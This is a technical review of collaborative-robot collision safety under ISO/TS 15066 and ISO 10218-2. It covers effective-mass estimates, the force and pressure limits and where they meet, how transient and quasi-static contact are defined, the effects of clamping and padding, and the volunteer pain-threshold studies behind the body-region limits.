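The robot's effective mass is the hardest value in the formula to determine. ISO/TS 15066 gives the approximation m_R = M/2 + m_L, where M is the total mass of the moving parts and m_L is the load. This approximation does not change with the arm's position or direction of motion.

But a real arm's effective mass depends on its pose, and a straight arm presents far more mass end-on than from the side. The more exact formula is

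1/m_u = uᵀ·J·M⁻¹·Jᵀ·u

Here u is the direction of the collision, and M is now the inertia matrix rather than a single mass. It describes how hard the joints are to accelerate in the current posture. J, the Jacobian, converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. The right-hand side is the acceleration a one-newton push in direction u would give the contact point, so a point that accelerates easily has a small effective mass.

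Kirschner and colleagues found that, for a Franka arm, the rule of thumb gave a mass of 5.54 kg and the posture-dependent formula gave 2.9 kg. Overestimating the mass this way makes the robot needlessly slow. But Zanella and colleagues point out that the rule can also underestimate the mass in some postures, and so permit a speed that may be unsafe.

The motors add more to the arm's effective mass than their size suggests. If a motor turns N times for each turn of the joint, its rotor's inertia is multiplied by N² at the joint, so a ratio of 80 to 1 multiplies it by 6,400. Morgan, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculate in *AthenaZero* that this effect more than doubles the effective mass of arms with high gear ratios. Their two-armed robot uses ratios of about 5 to 1 at the shoulders and elbows.

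Morgan and colleagues swung a 1 kg pendulum into the wrist of each robot. In these impacts, a Franka FR3 showed an effective mass of 3.3 kg and a peak force of 208 N, while AthenaZero showed 0.83 kg and 124 N. With those masses and equal stiffness, the two-mass model predicts that the Franka's force should be 1.3 times as high, but the measured ratio was 1.7. Effective mass matters, but something else must also have differed, perhaps the stiffness of the two surfaces. Software can make an arm feel lighter by measuring a push and yielding to it, but it can't respond before the push begins, so the first impact depends on the physical mass, as Morgan and colleagues note.

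The body's effective mass is also an estimate. Zanella and colleagues compare the specification's values with anatomy. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but the specification counts it as 2 kg because the upper arm and shoulder recoil with it. A thigh weighs about 9.8 kg but counts as 75 kg, the weight of the whole body, because a standing person can't pull it back.

*3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2020) reports 934 measurements of two cobots striking downwards onto a fixed sensor. The force varied by more than 100 per cent across the workspace and generally fell with distance from the robot's base and height above the table. The standard's formula gives one force for the whole workspace at a given speed, so its result was too high in some places and too low in others. A simple calculation of effective mass reproduced the trend, but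 Svarny and colleagues leave open whether mass explains all of it.

A better mass estimate doesn't guarantee a better prediction. Kirschner and colleagues used two estimates of the Franka arm's mass to choose speeds that should have produced 280 N on a hand with no room to recoil. The rule-of-thumb mass gave a speed of 0.40 m/s, and the measured forces were 228 N and 289 N at two positions. The posture-dependent mass gave 0.55 m/s, and the forces were 347 N and 413 N. The cruder estimate came closer, probably because it was too high and so made up for effects that the model leaves out. One of these may be stiff joint control, since Wang and colleagues got their best predictions by treating the whole arm as a single rigid body, as though its joints had locked.

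Both groups recommend measuring the forces on the actual robot. Kirschner and colleagues estimate that this takes about five hours for three contact points and two body parts. The engineer has to repeat the measurements after every change to the robot's workplace. That is a burden in a factory where the arm repeats one motion all day, and nobody could take the measurements in advance for a language-driven robot that composes a new motion for each request.

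## Force or pressure: why contact area makes two limits necessary

ISO/TS 15066 and ISO 10218-2 limit both the force and the pressure of a contact, because neither limit alone covers every shape of robot. Under DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guidance sheet from the German accident insurers, a contact fails if it exceeds either limit.

For a sustained squeeze on the back of the non-dominant hand, the limits are 140 N and 190 N/cm². A screw head with an area of 0.1 cm² pressing with 30 N is within the force limit but exceeds the pressure limit, because the pressure is at least 300 N/cm². A padded plate pressing with 200 N over 50 cm² exceeds the force limit, although its mean pressure is only 4 N/cm².

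### The curve and its break point

The two limits can be combined into one curve that gives the allowed force for each contact area. The insurers' research institute, then called BGIA, drew this curve in its recommendations on workplaces with collaborative robots (BGIA, 2009). The allowed force starts at zero and rises in a straight line whose slope is the pressure limit. Once it reaches the force limit, it stays there for any larger area.

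Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, a report on pain thresholds for the same insurers, give the formula. With p as the pressure limit and F as the force limit, the allowed force is

F(A) = p·A for areas up to F/p, and F(A) = F for larger areas.

For the back of the hand, the break-point area, F/p, is 140 N ÷ 190 N/cm², or about 0.74 cm², the area of a circle just under a centimetre across. A contact of 0.2 cm² may press with at most 38 N and one of 0.5 cm² with at most 95 N, but for any contact larger than 0.74 cm² the limit stays at 140 N.

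In the insurers' table, the break-point area ranges from 0.47 cm² on the pad of the dominant forefinger to 1.3 cm² at the shoulder joint. For brief impacts, the table doubles both the force and pressure limits everywhere except on the skull and face, so the break-point area stays the same.

Sharp edges and corners usually fall on the sloping part of the curve, and housings and padded arms on the flat part. According to DGUV, when a robot clamps a hand or forearm, pressure usually determines whether the contact passes. The sheet advises the engineer to lower the robot's force and speed settings if a contact fails. If the pressure is still too high, the engineer has to change the design, for example with larger surfaces, padding or an elastic gripper.

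### What each limit protects

The pressure limit protects the skin and the tissue just beneath it from a load concentrated on a small spot, as when a needle presses on a fingertip.

The force limit matters for large surfaces. The pressure limit for the breastbone is 120 N/cm². If that were the only limit, a padded plate of 100 cm² could push on the breastbone with 12,000 N, the weight of a small car. The force limit for the chest reduces this to 140 N. Spread evenly over the plate, 140 N comes to 1.4 N/cm², less than the pressure under an inflated blood-pressure cuff.

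DGUV gives two reasons for limiting force when the pressure is this low. A soft, broad push can still overload deeper tissue, and it can knock a person over. The danger of being knocked over depends little on how the contact feels on the skin.

Broad contacts can also hurt. Behrens and Pliske suggest that this is because the spinal cord adds up signals from pain-sensing nerve endings and passes them on only when the sum exceeds a threshold. A few strong signals from under a sharp edge can reach that threshold, and so can many weak signals from under a wide surface. They mention that differences in the density of these nerve endings across the body may also explain it.

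The summation idea is plausible, but to explain why a small contact hurts at a lower force, it needs the extra assumption that each nerve ending's signal grows faster than the pressure on it. If the signals were proportional to pressure and the endings were evenly spread, their sum would depend only on the total force, and contact area would make no difference. The study that Behrens and Pliske cite for summation concerned pain from brief touches with a heated probe, which may not work in the same way as pain from pressure.

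The effect of contact area itself has better support. Behrens and Pliske applied two probes to volunteers' bodies, a small aluminium block with rounded edges and a much larger foam probe, and increased the load until the volunteers felt slight pain. When the block slowly squeezed the back of the non-dominant hand, pain began at 44.5 N on average. With the foam probe, it began at 113.1 N. Different groups tried the two probes in these slow tests. In the impact tests, the same people tried both, and the averages were 88 N with the block and 207 N with the foam probe. The type of probe made a statistically significant difference at all 28 body locations tested.

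The foam probe was softer as well as larger, so area may not account for the whole difference. Two probes are also too few to show the shape of a curve. The sharp bend is a convenient way to combine two limits, but real pain thresholds may rise more smoothly.

### Peak pressure and how engineers measure it

The pressure limits apply to peak pressure, which can be much higher than the mean.

Behrens and Pliske's measurements with the aluminium block show that pain thresholds depend on the body part. On the non-dominant palm, pain began at an average force of 54.3 N and an average peak pressure of 55.5 N/cm². On the back of the same hand, the averages were 44.5 N and 146.9 N/cm². Dividing force by peak pressure gives an area of about 1 cm² for the palm but only 0.3 cm² for the back of the hand, although the block was the same. The soft palm probably spreads the load over the block's face, while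 the bones close under the skin on the back of the hand concentrate it.

The formula p·A therefore gives the right force only when the pressure is uniform. BGIA uses the break-point area as a rough guide to the smallest acceptable contact surface, and says that this assumes uniform pressure. A surface larger than the break-point area can still exceed the pressure limit if one ridge carries most of the load.

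Engineers find the peak with a pressure film, a thin flexible sheet that records how hard each part of it was pressed. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object* (2021), a test protocol from an EU-funded project on robot safety, describes an instrument with a force sensor at the bottom, then a spring, a layer of soft material and the film on top. The engineer chooses the spring and soft layer to imitate the body part at risk, fixes the instrument to a stiff support and lets the robot run into it at its working speed. The sensor records the force over time, and the film records the pressure across the contact area. ISO calls this instrument a pressure-force measurement device.

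The film's resolution matters because a large sensing cell would average out a narrow peak. BGIA asked for cells no larger than 10 mm². For workplaces without a suitable sensor, it suggested taking an imprint of the contact and dividing the force by the imprint's area, which gives only the mean pressure.

The film in the COVR protocol produces a single image for the whole contact, so it can't show when the peak occurred. The engineer has to use the highest value for both the initial impact and the squeeze that follows. A momentary spike can therefore make the robot fail the stricter limit for sustained contact. Humidity and temperature also affect the film, and a rough surface can produce tiny peaks, which the protocol suggests smoothing with a thin microfibre cloth. The protocol recommends measuring force alone first, because a robot that exceeds the force limit fails regardless of the pressure.

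Laboratories can also measure similar pain thresholds for force but different ones for pressure. Behrens and Pliske repeated slow squeezing tests from the University of Mainz, the source of the pressure limits in ISO/TS 15066, using the same kind of apparatus. Pain began at forces fairly close to those from Mainz, but at much lower pressures at most body locations. For the dominant palm, the Mainz limit is 260 N/cm² and theirs would be 70 N/cm². They don't believe the Mainz values represent people's actual pain thresholds, and they recommend replacing them. Their comparison group had only 11 people, versus about 100 at Mainz, but they note that a South Korean study produced results similar to theirs.

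This disagreement affects where the curve bends. The table gives the break-point area for a sustained squeeze under three sets of limits.

| Body location | BGIA, 2009 | ISO/TS 15066, 2016 | Behrens and Pliske's proposal, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back of the non-dominant hand | 135 N ÷ 60 N/cm² = 2.3 cm² | 140 N ÷ 190 N/cm² = 0.74 cm² | 140 N ÷ 180 N/cm² = 0.78 cm² |
| Dominant palm | 135 N ÷ 60 N/cm² = 2.3 cm² | 140 N ÷ 260 N/cm² = 0.54 cm² | 190 N ÷ 70 N/cm² = 2.7 cm² |
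| Shoulder joint | 210 N ÷ 70 N/cm² = 3.0 cm² | 210 N ÷ 160 N/cm² = 1.3 cm² | 70 N ÷ 60 N/cm² = 1.2 cm² |
| Thigh muscle | 220 N ÷ 80 N/cm² = 2.8 cm² | 220 N ÷ 250 N/cm² = 0.88 cm² | 160 N ÷ 80 N/cm² = 2.0 cm² |

When a rounded fingertip touches a palm over 1 cm², the current limits allow 140 N, and only the force limit matters. Under the 2019 proposal, the pressure limit would reduce the allowed force to 70 N.

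### Does twice the contact area allow twice the speed?

Zanella and colleagues state that a robot's allowed speed rises in proportion to its contact area. They say that increasing the area from 1 to 2 cm², for example, lets the robot move twice as fast.

The claim is correct on the sloping part of the curve, where the allowed force is p·A. In the collision model, the allowed speed is proportional to the allowed force. Beyond the break point, the allowed force stops rising, so the allowed speed does too.

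When the 4 kg robot from the earlier examples briefly hits the back of a free hand, the limits double to 280 N and 380 N/cm². If the pressure is spread evenly, a contact area of 0.3 cm² allows a force of 114 N and a speed of 0.58 m/s. Doubling the area to 0.6 cm² doubles the allowed speed to 1.15 m/s. At 1 cm², however, the force limit already applies and holds the speed to 1.4 m/s, so increasing the area to 2 cm² does not raise it.

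At the shoulder joint, where the curve bends at a larger area, going from 1 to 2 cm² raises the allowed speed by 31 per cent. Zanella and colleagues' example doesn't work at any body location under the current limits. It would also fail under the limits for brief impacts that Behrens and Pliske proposed in 2019, because those curves all bend before 2 cm².

The error would be serious for a large surface. An engineer who treated the 140 N limit for a hand as 140 N per cm² would allow 2,800 N for a 20 cm² pad, more than enough to crush the hand.

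Zanella and colleagues base their advice on the view that the tabulated forces were typically calculated from the pressure limits, assuming a contact area of at most 1 cm². According to the insurers' notes from DGUV, the force limits instead come from a review of 180 publications and mark the threshold of minor injury, while the pressure limits come from volunteers' reports of the onset of pain. KANBrief (2010) also reports that the institute searched the injury literature to set its original limits.

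The limit values support the insurers. The force and pressure limits have the same numerical value at the forehead (130), the lower back (210) and the kneecap (220) but differ at most other places, so the force limits are not simply the pressure limits multiplied by 1 cm². For example, the nine locations on the hands and fingers have pressure limits from 190 to 300 N/cm² but share one force limit of 140 N.

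Even the three matches appear to be coincidences. BGIA had already set force limits of 130, 210 and 220 N for those body regions in 2009, when the pressure limits were only 30, 70 and 80 N/cm², so BGIA can't have calculated those force limits from the later pressure values. Of the 12 body regions in the 2017 table, nine kept their 2009 force limit and three changed by 5 or 10 N, while the pressure limits rose severalfold at many locations.

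### What padding does to pressure and force

Padding lowers the pressure because a soft surface moulds to the body and spreads the force over a larger area. Suppose a robot presses steadily with 100 N through a metal corner with an area of 0.5 cm². The mean pressure is 200 N/cm², which exceeds the limit for the back of the hand. A pad that spreads the force over 20 cm² reduces the mean pressure to 5 N/cm². The force is still 100 N, because the robot's motors set it and the pad only transmits it.

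Padding can also lower the force during an impact, but by how much depends partly on whether the body part can move away.

Svarny and colleagues tested collisions with both movable and fixed targets. When the target could move, a soft skin cut the peak force by 46 per cent on a 255 kg industrial arm not designed to work near people, about the same reduction as on the two cobots described earlier. When the target was fixed, a skin that only cushioned the impact reduced the peak force by an average of 6 per cent on the UR10e in its least restrictive safety setting. In the downward direction, the force was 1 per cent higher with the skin. On the KUKA iiwa, the average reduction was 26 or 32 per cent, depending on how the robot stopped after its own sensors detected the collision.

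A fixed target can't move away, so the robot keeps pressing into it until the arm stops. Svarny and colleagues also point out that a soft skin can delay the stop, because it absorbs the start of the collision and so the arm's own sensors take longer to detect the contact.

A skin that detects the touch itself avoids this delay. When the skin on the KUKA iiwa immediately cut power to the motors, the peak force against a fixed target was 40 or 67 per cent lower than without the skin, again depending on the robot's own stop setting.

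The type of pad matters as well. Svarny and colleagues tried two pads on the UR10e without letting either trigger a stop. Against a movable target, one reduced the peak force by 39 per cent and the other by 49 per cent. Against a fixed target, the reductions were 4 and 16 per cent.

On the KUKA iiwa, the force that remained after the impact also exceeded the 140 N limit for a trapped hand in some tests, even with the pad in place. If pressure had been the only limit, those contacts could have passed, because the pad was soft and the target was flat.

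## Brief impact and sustained squeeze: how the standard divides contact

A pad can soften an impact and still leave a hand pinned under a robot that keeps pushing. ISO/TS 15066 therefore sets lower limits for sustained squeezing than for brief impacts, and an engineer has to decide which kind of contact applies before looking up a limit. For a hand, the allowed force is twice as high for a brief impact as for a sustained squeeze, and the allowed speed can differ by much more.

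### Two definitions and a half-second boundary

The ISO specification defines a contact as quasi-static if the body part "can be clamped" between a moving part of the robot system and another fixed or moving part of the workplace. In a transient contact, the body part "is not clamped" and can recoil or retract. Neither definition mentions time.

The two definitions overlap slightly, because a body part that "can be" clamped may be one that "is not" clamped yet. If a robot descends on a hand held five centimetres above a table, the hand is free at first touch but may be clamped a moment later, so the first touch fits both definitions. ISO still requires the engineer to determine in advance which type each foreseeable contact would be.

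Fourteen pages later, the standard defines both kinds of contact again and adds duration. According to Kirschner and colleagues, a quasi-static contact must also last for an extended time, and a transient contact must be short. Zanella and colleagues put the boundary at 0.5 seconds.

The limits for transient contact are twice those for quasi-static contact. DGUV traces this factor to two publications, from 1997 and 2003, and notes that the literature supports a factor of at least two and usually more. Researchers have since measured the ratio for individual body parts, as the next section describes.

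The standard gives no multiplier for the skull, forehead and face. Zanella and colleagues take this to mean that the sustained limits, 130 N for the skull and 65 N for the face, also apply to brief impacts. DGUV wants the workplace layout to rule out contact with the head, and asks for measurements where it can't.

### Reading a force curve

Suppose a robot comes down on a hand resting on a table, and an engineer records the force. The force climbs steeply to a first peak as the hand and table stop the moving arm. For the 4 kg robot from the earlier examples, this takes about a hundredth of a second. The force then drops and settles at a plateau while the motors hold the arm against the hand, until the robot backs off or somebody frees the hand.

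When a robot clamps a hand, the engineer compares the first force peak with the transient limit of 280 N and the plateau with the quasi-static limit of 140 N. DGUV prescribes this procedure for clamping and requires any other peaks to stay under the transient limit too. When a robot bumps into someone in free space, the engineer checks only the maximum force, because the person moves away and no plateau follows.

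The instrument has to sample fast enough to record the peak. DGUV asks for at least 1,000 readings a second, with a filter that removes frequencies above 100 hertz.

### Two questions in one definition

Kirschner and colleagues object that "transient" and "quasi-static" each cover two separate questions, whether the body part can move away and how long the force lasts. The answers can combine in four ways.

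| | The force is brief | The force lasts |
|---|---|---|
| **The body part can move away** | A robot bumps an upper arm. Transient under both pairs of definitions. | A robot leans on the shoulder of someone standing in the open. Transient under the first pair, neither under the second. |
| **The body part is trapped** | A robot strikes a hand on a table and springs back. Quasi-static under the first pair, neither under the second. | A robot pins a hand to a table. Quasi-static under both pairs. |

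The short blow to a trapped hand matters most in practice. Almost all cobots now react when they detect a collision, and many retreat, so contact that might have become clamping ends within a fraction of a second. Kirschner and colleagues quote a 2017 white paper from the TÜV Austria Group that describes transient contact as lasting at most half a second, after which the person can withdraw. The blow could count as transient under that description, since the hand is free once the robot retreats, but it is quasi-static under the specification's first definition because the hand can't recoil.

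Measuring devices automatically compare the early part of the curve with the transient limit and the later part with the quasi-static limit, whether or not the body part could have moved, so they don't resolve the conflict.

Of these combinations, a long push on a free shoulder is closest to the request for a gentle hand on the shoulder. Under the first definition, the push is transient however long it lasts, because the person can step away. Taken literally, that would allow a robot to press on a shoulder with 420 N for a minute. With a measuring device, the 210 N limit would apply to the later part of the push, which is more sensible, but 210 N is still a very heavy push. Zanella and colleagues point out that standards have done little to address sustained contact, such as guiding a person or carrying something together. Prolonged or repeated loads can strain muscles and joints even if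 no single moment is painful.

Kirschner and colleagues want to keep the duration of contact separate from whether the person is trapped, because both affect the injury. A sharp tool that briefly touches a trapped hand may only graze it, but if the tool keeps pressing it will probably cut or pierce the skin. Someone who can pull away is likely to get a shallower cut.

### What trapping does to the force

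In the collision formula, a trapped body part behaves as if it had infinite mass. The reduced mass μ then equals the robot's effective mass m_R, and the peak force becomes

F = v·√(m_R·k)

Trapping therefore multiplies the force by √(1 + m_R/m_H), where m_H is the effective mass of the free body part. For a 4 kg robot and a 0.6 kg hand, the factor is 2.8. The table gives the peak force at 0.25 m/s.

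| Robot's effective mass | Free hand | Trapped hand | Free back | Trapped back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 42 N | 68 N | 46 N | 47 N |
| 4 kg | 49 N | 137 N | 89 N | 94 N |
| 8 kg | 51 N | 194 N | 121 N | 132 N |

A trapped hand can't move away with the robot, so it has to bring the robot to a stop. It absorbs 0.125 J from the 4 kg robot, nearly eight times as much as a free hand. Doubling the robot's mass raises the force on a trapped hand by 41 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for a free one. Trapping the back against a wall makes little difference because the back is already so heavy.

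If the motors keep pushing with a steady 50 N during the collision, the peak force on the trapped hand rises from 137 N to 196 N, compared with 56 N on a free hand.

The same effect distorts measurements. DGUV has engineers fix the measuring device in place, even when testing a bump in free space, so that the results are reproducible. A fixed device can't recoil, so it would read about 137 N for an impact that puts 49 N on a free hand. The later measurement specification, ISO/PAS 5672, has separate methods for crushing and impact. For impact, engineers can use either a device with a movable measuring unit or a fixed device whose readings they convert.

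### Four robots and a trapped hand

Kirschner and colleagues identified several ways an engineer could assess a brief impact to a trapped hand, and tested how much the choice of definition matters.

The most permissive reading classes the impact as transient and uses the hand's own mass of 0.6 kg in the formula, although the hand can't move. Another reading keeps the transient limit of 280 N but treats the hand's mass as infinite. An engineer can also skip the formula, measure the force and compare it with either 280 N or 140 N.

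The researchers calculated speeds for four commercial robots and ran each robot into a fixed Pilz measuring device, once near the centre of its workspace and once 10 to 20 centimetres farther out.

| Robot | Speed if the formula treats the hand as free | Speed if the formula treats the hand as trapped | Measured force at the second speed, central position | Measured force at the second speed, outer position |
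|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Robots UR10e | 1.25 m/s | 0.28 m/s | 316 N | 230 N |
| Franka Emika | 1.29 m/s | 0.40 m/s | 289 N | 228 N |
| KUKA iiwa 14 | 1.27 m/s | 0.36 m/s | 368 N | 279 N |
| Techman TM5-700 | 1.25 m/s | 0.28 m/s | 427 N | 292 N |

Kirschner and colleagues did not run the tests at the higher speeds because they expected the forces to exceed 500 N, the most the device could take. The formula for a trapped hand suggests roughly 830 to 1,150 N, three to four times the specification's limit. An engineer could arrive at those speeds by following the specification's model and one published interpretation of its terms.

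The lower speeds were much safer, but five of the eight measurements still exceeded 280 N, even though the formula had predicted only 253 to 258 N at those speeds. The Techman robot produced the highest force of all, 427 N. For that robot the researchers had to use the total mass in place of the mass of the moving parts, which should have made the predicted force too high.

Every robot also hit 27 to 46 per cent harder at the central position, although the formula had given each robot the same speed for both positions.

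An engineer who classed the blow as quasi-static would have to keep its force under 140 N. If force is proportional to speed, the formula's speeds would halve, to between 0.14 and 0.20 m/s. The speeds permitted by the strictest and loosest readings of the document therefore differ by a factor of six to nine for the same robot striking the same hand.

Kirschner and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the formula for this kind of contact. A usable model would need to include how quickly the robot senses a collision and how far it travels before it stops, both of which vary with its position. They propose that engineers instead use predefined maps of the forces each robot produces at various speeds and positions. An engineer could look up the speed at which a robot is likely to reach 280 N, start testing there, and finish in fewer trials than the six or so the researchers needed for each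 contact point.

They also propose calling a contact constrained or unconstrained, depending on whether the body part can move away, and calling each phase of the force dynamic or quasi-static. The blow to the trapped hand would then be a constrained contact with only a dynamic phase.

### A speed limit for a body part that can't recoil

Zanella and colleagues keep the formula but change its inputs. They criticise ISO/TS 15066 for lowering the force limit in quasi-static contact without changing the mass of the body part. For a Franka arm with a mass of 5.5 kg, the 140 N limit and a hand of 0.6 kg give an allowed speed of 0.69 m/s. If the hand is trapped, that speed would produce about 450 N, an increase by a factor of 3.2 that halving the limit does not offset.

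Their proposal for places where clamping is possible is to treat the body part as immovable and apply the quasi-static limits. The robot's entire kinetic energy then has to be no more than the tissue can store at the sustained limit:

½·m_R·v² ≤ F_max²/(2k)

They calculated the resulting speeds for a Franka arm without a tool, at points 5 centimetres apart across its workspace and in 20 directions at each point. The table gives averages calculated from the percentages they report.

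| Body region | Free to recoil, posture-dependent robot mass | Possibly trapped, posture-dependent robot mass | Possibly trapped, rule-of-thumb robot mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 2.21 m/s | 0.57 m/s | 0.31 m/s |
| Lower arms and wrists | 1.69 m/s | 0.62 m/s | 0.34 m/s |
| Back and shoulders | 1.77 m/s | 0.87 m/s | 0.48 m/s |
| Face | 0.22 m/s | 0.18 m/s | 0.10 m/s |

The speeds for hands look too high. With the specification's stiffness of 75 N/mm and limit of 140 N, the formula gives 0.22 m/s in the last column, not 0.31. At 0.31 m/s, a trapped hand would receive about 200 N. The relative reduction doesn't depend on the stiffness or the force limit, so the main finding still holds that the hand, which has the highest allowed speed when free, has its speed limit cut by the largest proportion when trapped.

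If a robot can't tell which body part it will touch or whether that part can move away, it must keep to the lowest calculated speed limit, 0.10 m/s. Zanella and colleagues say that with good enough perception, it could move more than ten times as fast in many situations. They also object to applying the limit for trapped body parts everywhere. The energy-tank controller by Benzi and colleagues does this implicitly by limiting the robot's total kinetic energy, so it slows the robot even around people who have room to step back.

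The proposal holds the first peak on a trapped hand to the sustained limit of 140 N, which is stricter than the 280 N the DGUV procedure allows. For the 4 kg robot, the formula gives a speed of 0.26 m/s under the proposal and 0.51 m/s under the DGUV limit. A peak of a few hundredths of a second probably doesn't need such a strict limit, but the extra margin is useful as long as engineers choose speeds by formula. The Techman robot exceeded its predicted force by 65 per cent, and a robot meant to reach 140 N could exceed that force by the same proportion and still stay below 280 N.

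### Did the 2025 standard settle the question?

A 2020 draft of the new ISO 10218-2 moved the first pair of definitions into footnotes and added guidance on measuring forces. Kirschner and colleagues considered this an improvement, but thought it still didn't separate the kinds of contact properly.

The published standard doesn't appear to have gone much further. It has a group of contact-related terms and a new annex on validating power and force limiting, but ISO still titles the annex of limits "Limits for quasi-static and transient contact". According to IBF Solutions, contact is quasi-static if the person is clamped and can't evade the robot, and transient if the person is only pushed and can. Its explanation doesn't mention duration. On this reading, the short blow to a trapped hand is quasi-static, as it was under the first definition in 2016, and the engineer still needs a rule for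 its first peak. Zanella and colleagues still use the half-second boundary a year after the standard's publication.

ISO's draft report on machinery in general divides contacts differently. It has two groups for impulsive contacts, two for quasi-static contacts that are "sustained or trapping", and one for sliding. The hand resting on a free shoulder fits the quasi-static groups, since a sustained contact no longer has to be a trapping one. It is still unclear where the blow to the trapped hand belongs, because it is both impulsive and trapping.

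### A gentle touch needs a speed and a force

The two parts of the force curve have different causes. The first peak depends on the arm's speed on arrival, its mass and the stiffness of the contact, and it is usually over before the controller can respond. The plateau depends on how hard the controller then makes the motors push, and the arrival speed has no effect on it.

A robot can therefore fail in two ways. Suppose the 4 kg robot lands on a trapped hand at 0.05 m/s and then gradually increases its push to 200 N. Its first peak is only 27 N, but the plateau is well over the 140 N limit, and slowing down wouldn't lower it. If the robot lands at 0.6 m/s and backs off immediately, there is no plateau, but the first peak is about 330 N, and a lower commanded force would do little to reduce it.

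*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes a system that handles the impact and the squeeze separately. Its safety software controls the robot's motion to keep the first force peak within the transient limit, and a force sensor at the end of the arm triggers a reaction that limits the squeeze afterwards. In tests against a fixed Pilz device, with several tool shapes and settings for different body parts, no measured force exceeded the corresponding transient limit.

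Engineers also have to check the two phases separately. In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), the force in quasi-static contact averaged 98 ± 44 N, against a limit of 140 N. The researchers had put foam on the measuring device and estimate that the force would have averaged 117 ± 53 N without it. They regard the result as safe, but the limit applies to each contact, not to the average, and without the foam a contact at the upper end of the spread would reach 170 N. For transient contact, they used a pendulum and calculated the force from an assumed contact time of 20 to 30 milliseconds, so that result depends on the assumption.

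The robot told to put its hand gently on someone can exceed 10 N of contact force even if its motors' push is capped at 10 N. If the person's hand is resting on a table and the 4 kg robot arrives at 0.25 m/s, the arm's momentum alone produces 137 N. To keep the first peak under 10 N as well, the robot has to arrive at no more than 0.018 m/s, or 0.05 m/s if the person is holding the hand in the air.

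## Limits for each part of the body and the studies behind them

The 140 N limit for a trapped hand and the 210 N limit for a shoulder come from a table that covers 29 points on the body, grouped into 12 regions. DGUV prints the table in its guidance sheet and notes that ISO/TS 15066 contains the same values. Six of the regions appear here, with limits for brief impacts calculated by doubling the limits for trapped body parts, as the sheet specifies.

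| Body region | Sustained force | Sustained peak pressure | Brief force | Brief peak pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | no multiplier | no multiplier |
| Chest | 140 N | 120–170 N/cm² | 280 N | 240–340 N/cm² |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 140 N/cm² | 220 N | 280 N/cm² |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 190–300 N/cm² | 280 N | 380–600 N/cm² |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 220–250 N/cm² | 440 N | 440–500 N/cm² |
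| Lower legs | 130 N | 210–220 N/cm² | 260 N | 420–440 N/cm² |

Each region has a single force limit, but the pressure limit can vary from point to point within it. Of the six, the face has the lowest force and pressure limits. The thigh has the highest force limit, and a fingertip has the highest pressure limit.

### Pain in one column, injury in the other

The force and pressure columns refer to different kinds of harm. The pressure limits mark the onset of slight pain in volunteers at the University of Mainz. *Pressure pain thresholds* (Umbreit, 2017) describes tests on 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, 57 of them men. A machine pressed a plunger against 29 sites on each person's body while a film under the plunger recorded the pressure. Ordinary instruments measure only the force or the mean pressure, and the researchers wanted to know whether local peaks triggered the pain.

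The force limits come from the insurers' literature review and are meant to keep any injury below grade 1 (minor injury) on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which trauma doctors use. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a web page on the history of the limits, describes the onset of injury as swelling or a small bruise.

A broad, padded contact can therefore stay within the force limit and still hurt. Behrens and Elkmann (2019) report in *From Head to Toe* that volunteer tests had verified the pressure values but that nobody had verified the force values. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, treat all the existing limits as untested on people, which overlooks the work at Mainz.

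### How the Fraunhofer tests worked

Between 2015 and 2019, the Fraunhofer IFF research institute in Magdeburg ran three studies to fill this gap. Behrens and Pliske report on 112 working-age volunteers in five groups.

For slow squeezing, the researchers strapped the body part in place and turned a hand crank that pushed a rod against it. The volunteer held a three-position switch, and the crank moved the rod only while the switch was in the second position. At the first slight pain, the volunteer pushed the switch to the third position, which made the rod spring back.

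For impacts, the researchers used a pendulum weighing about 6 or 16 kg. The supervisor released it from a notch, caught it after it bounced off the volunteer, and raised it for the next, slightly faster impact. This went on until the volunteer said "stop" or the pendulum reached its top speed of 1.25 m/s. Since the pain threshold lay between the last two impacts, the researchers took the midpoint.

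Either machine could carry the "semi-sharp" aluminium block, 14 mm square, or the "blunt" foam disc, 30 mm across. Only the block had a pressure film, so the pressure results come from the block and the proposed force limits from the disc. Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds, because people tend to tense their muscles when they know a blow is coming.

Doctors recommended testing the arms and legs first. The team moved on to the head and trunk only after those tests showed that pain began at far lower forces than serious injury. The doctors ruled out testing the neck muscle because a load there could affect nerves that control vital functions and make the volunteer faint. The proposed neck limits are estimates, set 10% above the results for the jaw muscle.

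### The effect of duration and contact area

At all 28 locations, pain began at a higher force in a brief impact than in a slow squeeze, and at a higher force with the foam disc than with the block. Behrens and Pliske used a statistical model to separate the two effects. In their model, an impact raised the force at which pain began by a factor of 1.2 to 2.7, depending on the location, and replacing the block with the disc raised it by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. The contact surface therefore mattered about as much as the duration.

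The next table compares the standard's force limits with those Behrens and Pliske derived from the onset of pain under the foam disc.

| Location | Squeeze, standard | Squeeze, pain-based | Impact, standard | Impact, pain-based | Measured factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breastbone | 140 N | 90 N | 280 N | 110 N | 1.2 |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 60 N | 220 N | 80 N | 1.3 |
| Shoulder joint | 210 N | 70 N | 420 N | 110 N | 1.6 |
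| Dominant palm | 140 N | 190 N | 280 N | 480 N | 2.5 |
| Thigh muscle | 220 N | 160 N | 440 N | 220 N | 1.4 |
| Shin | 130 N | 150 N | 260 N | 270 N | 1.8 |

The standard's limits are below the onset of pain for the palm and shin, but well above it for the trunk and shoulder. In 200 squeezing trials on the shoulder joint, the highest force anyone reached before reporting pain was 168 N, so at the standard's limit of 210 N every volunteer would have been in at least slight pain. A robot with a padded hand could press that hard and still comply, because the force limit at the shoulder is stricter than the pressure limit for contact areas above 1.3 cm², and the disc used in the trials measured 7 cm².

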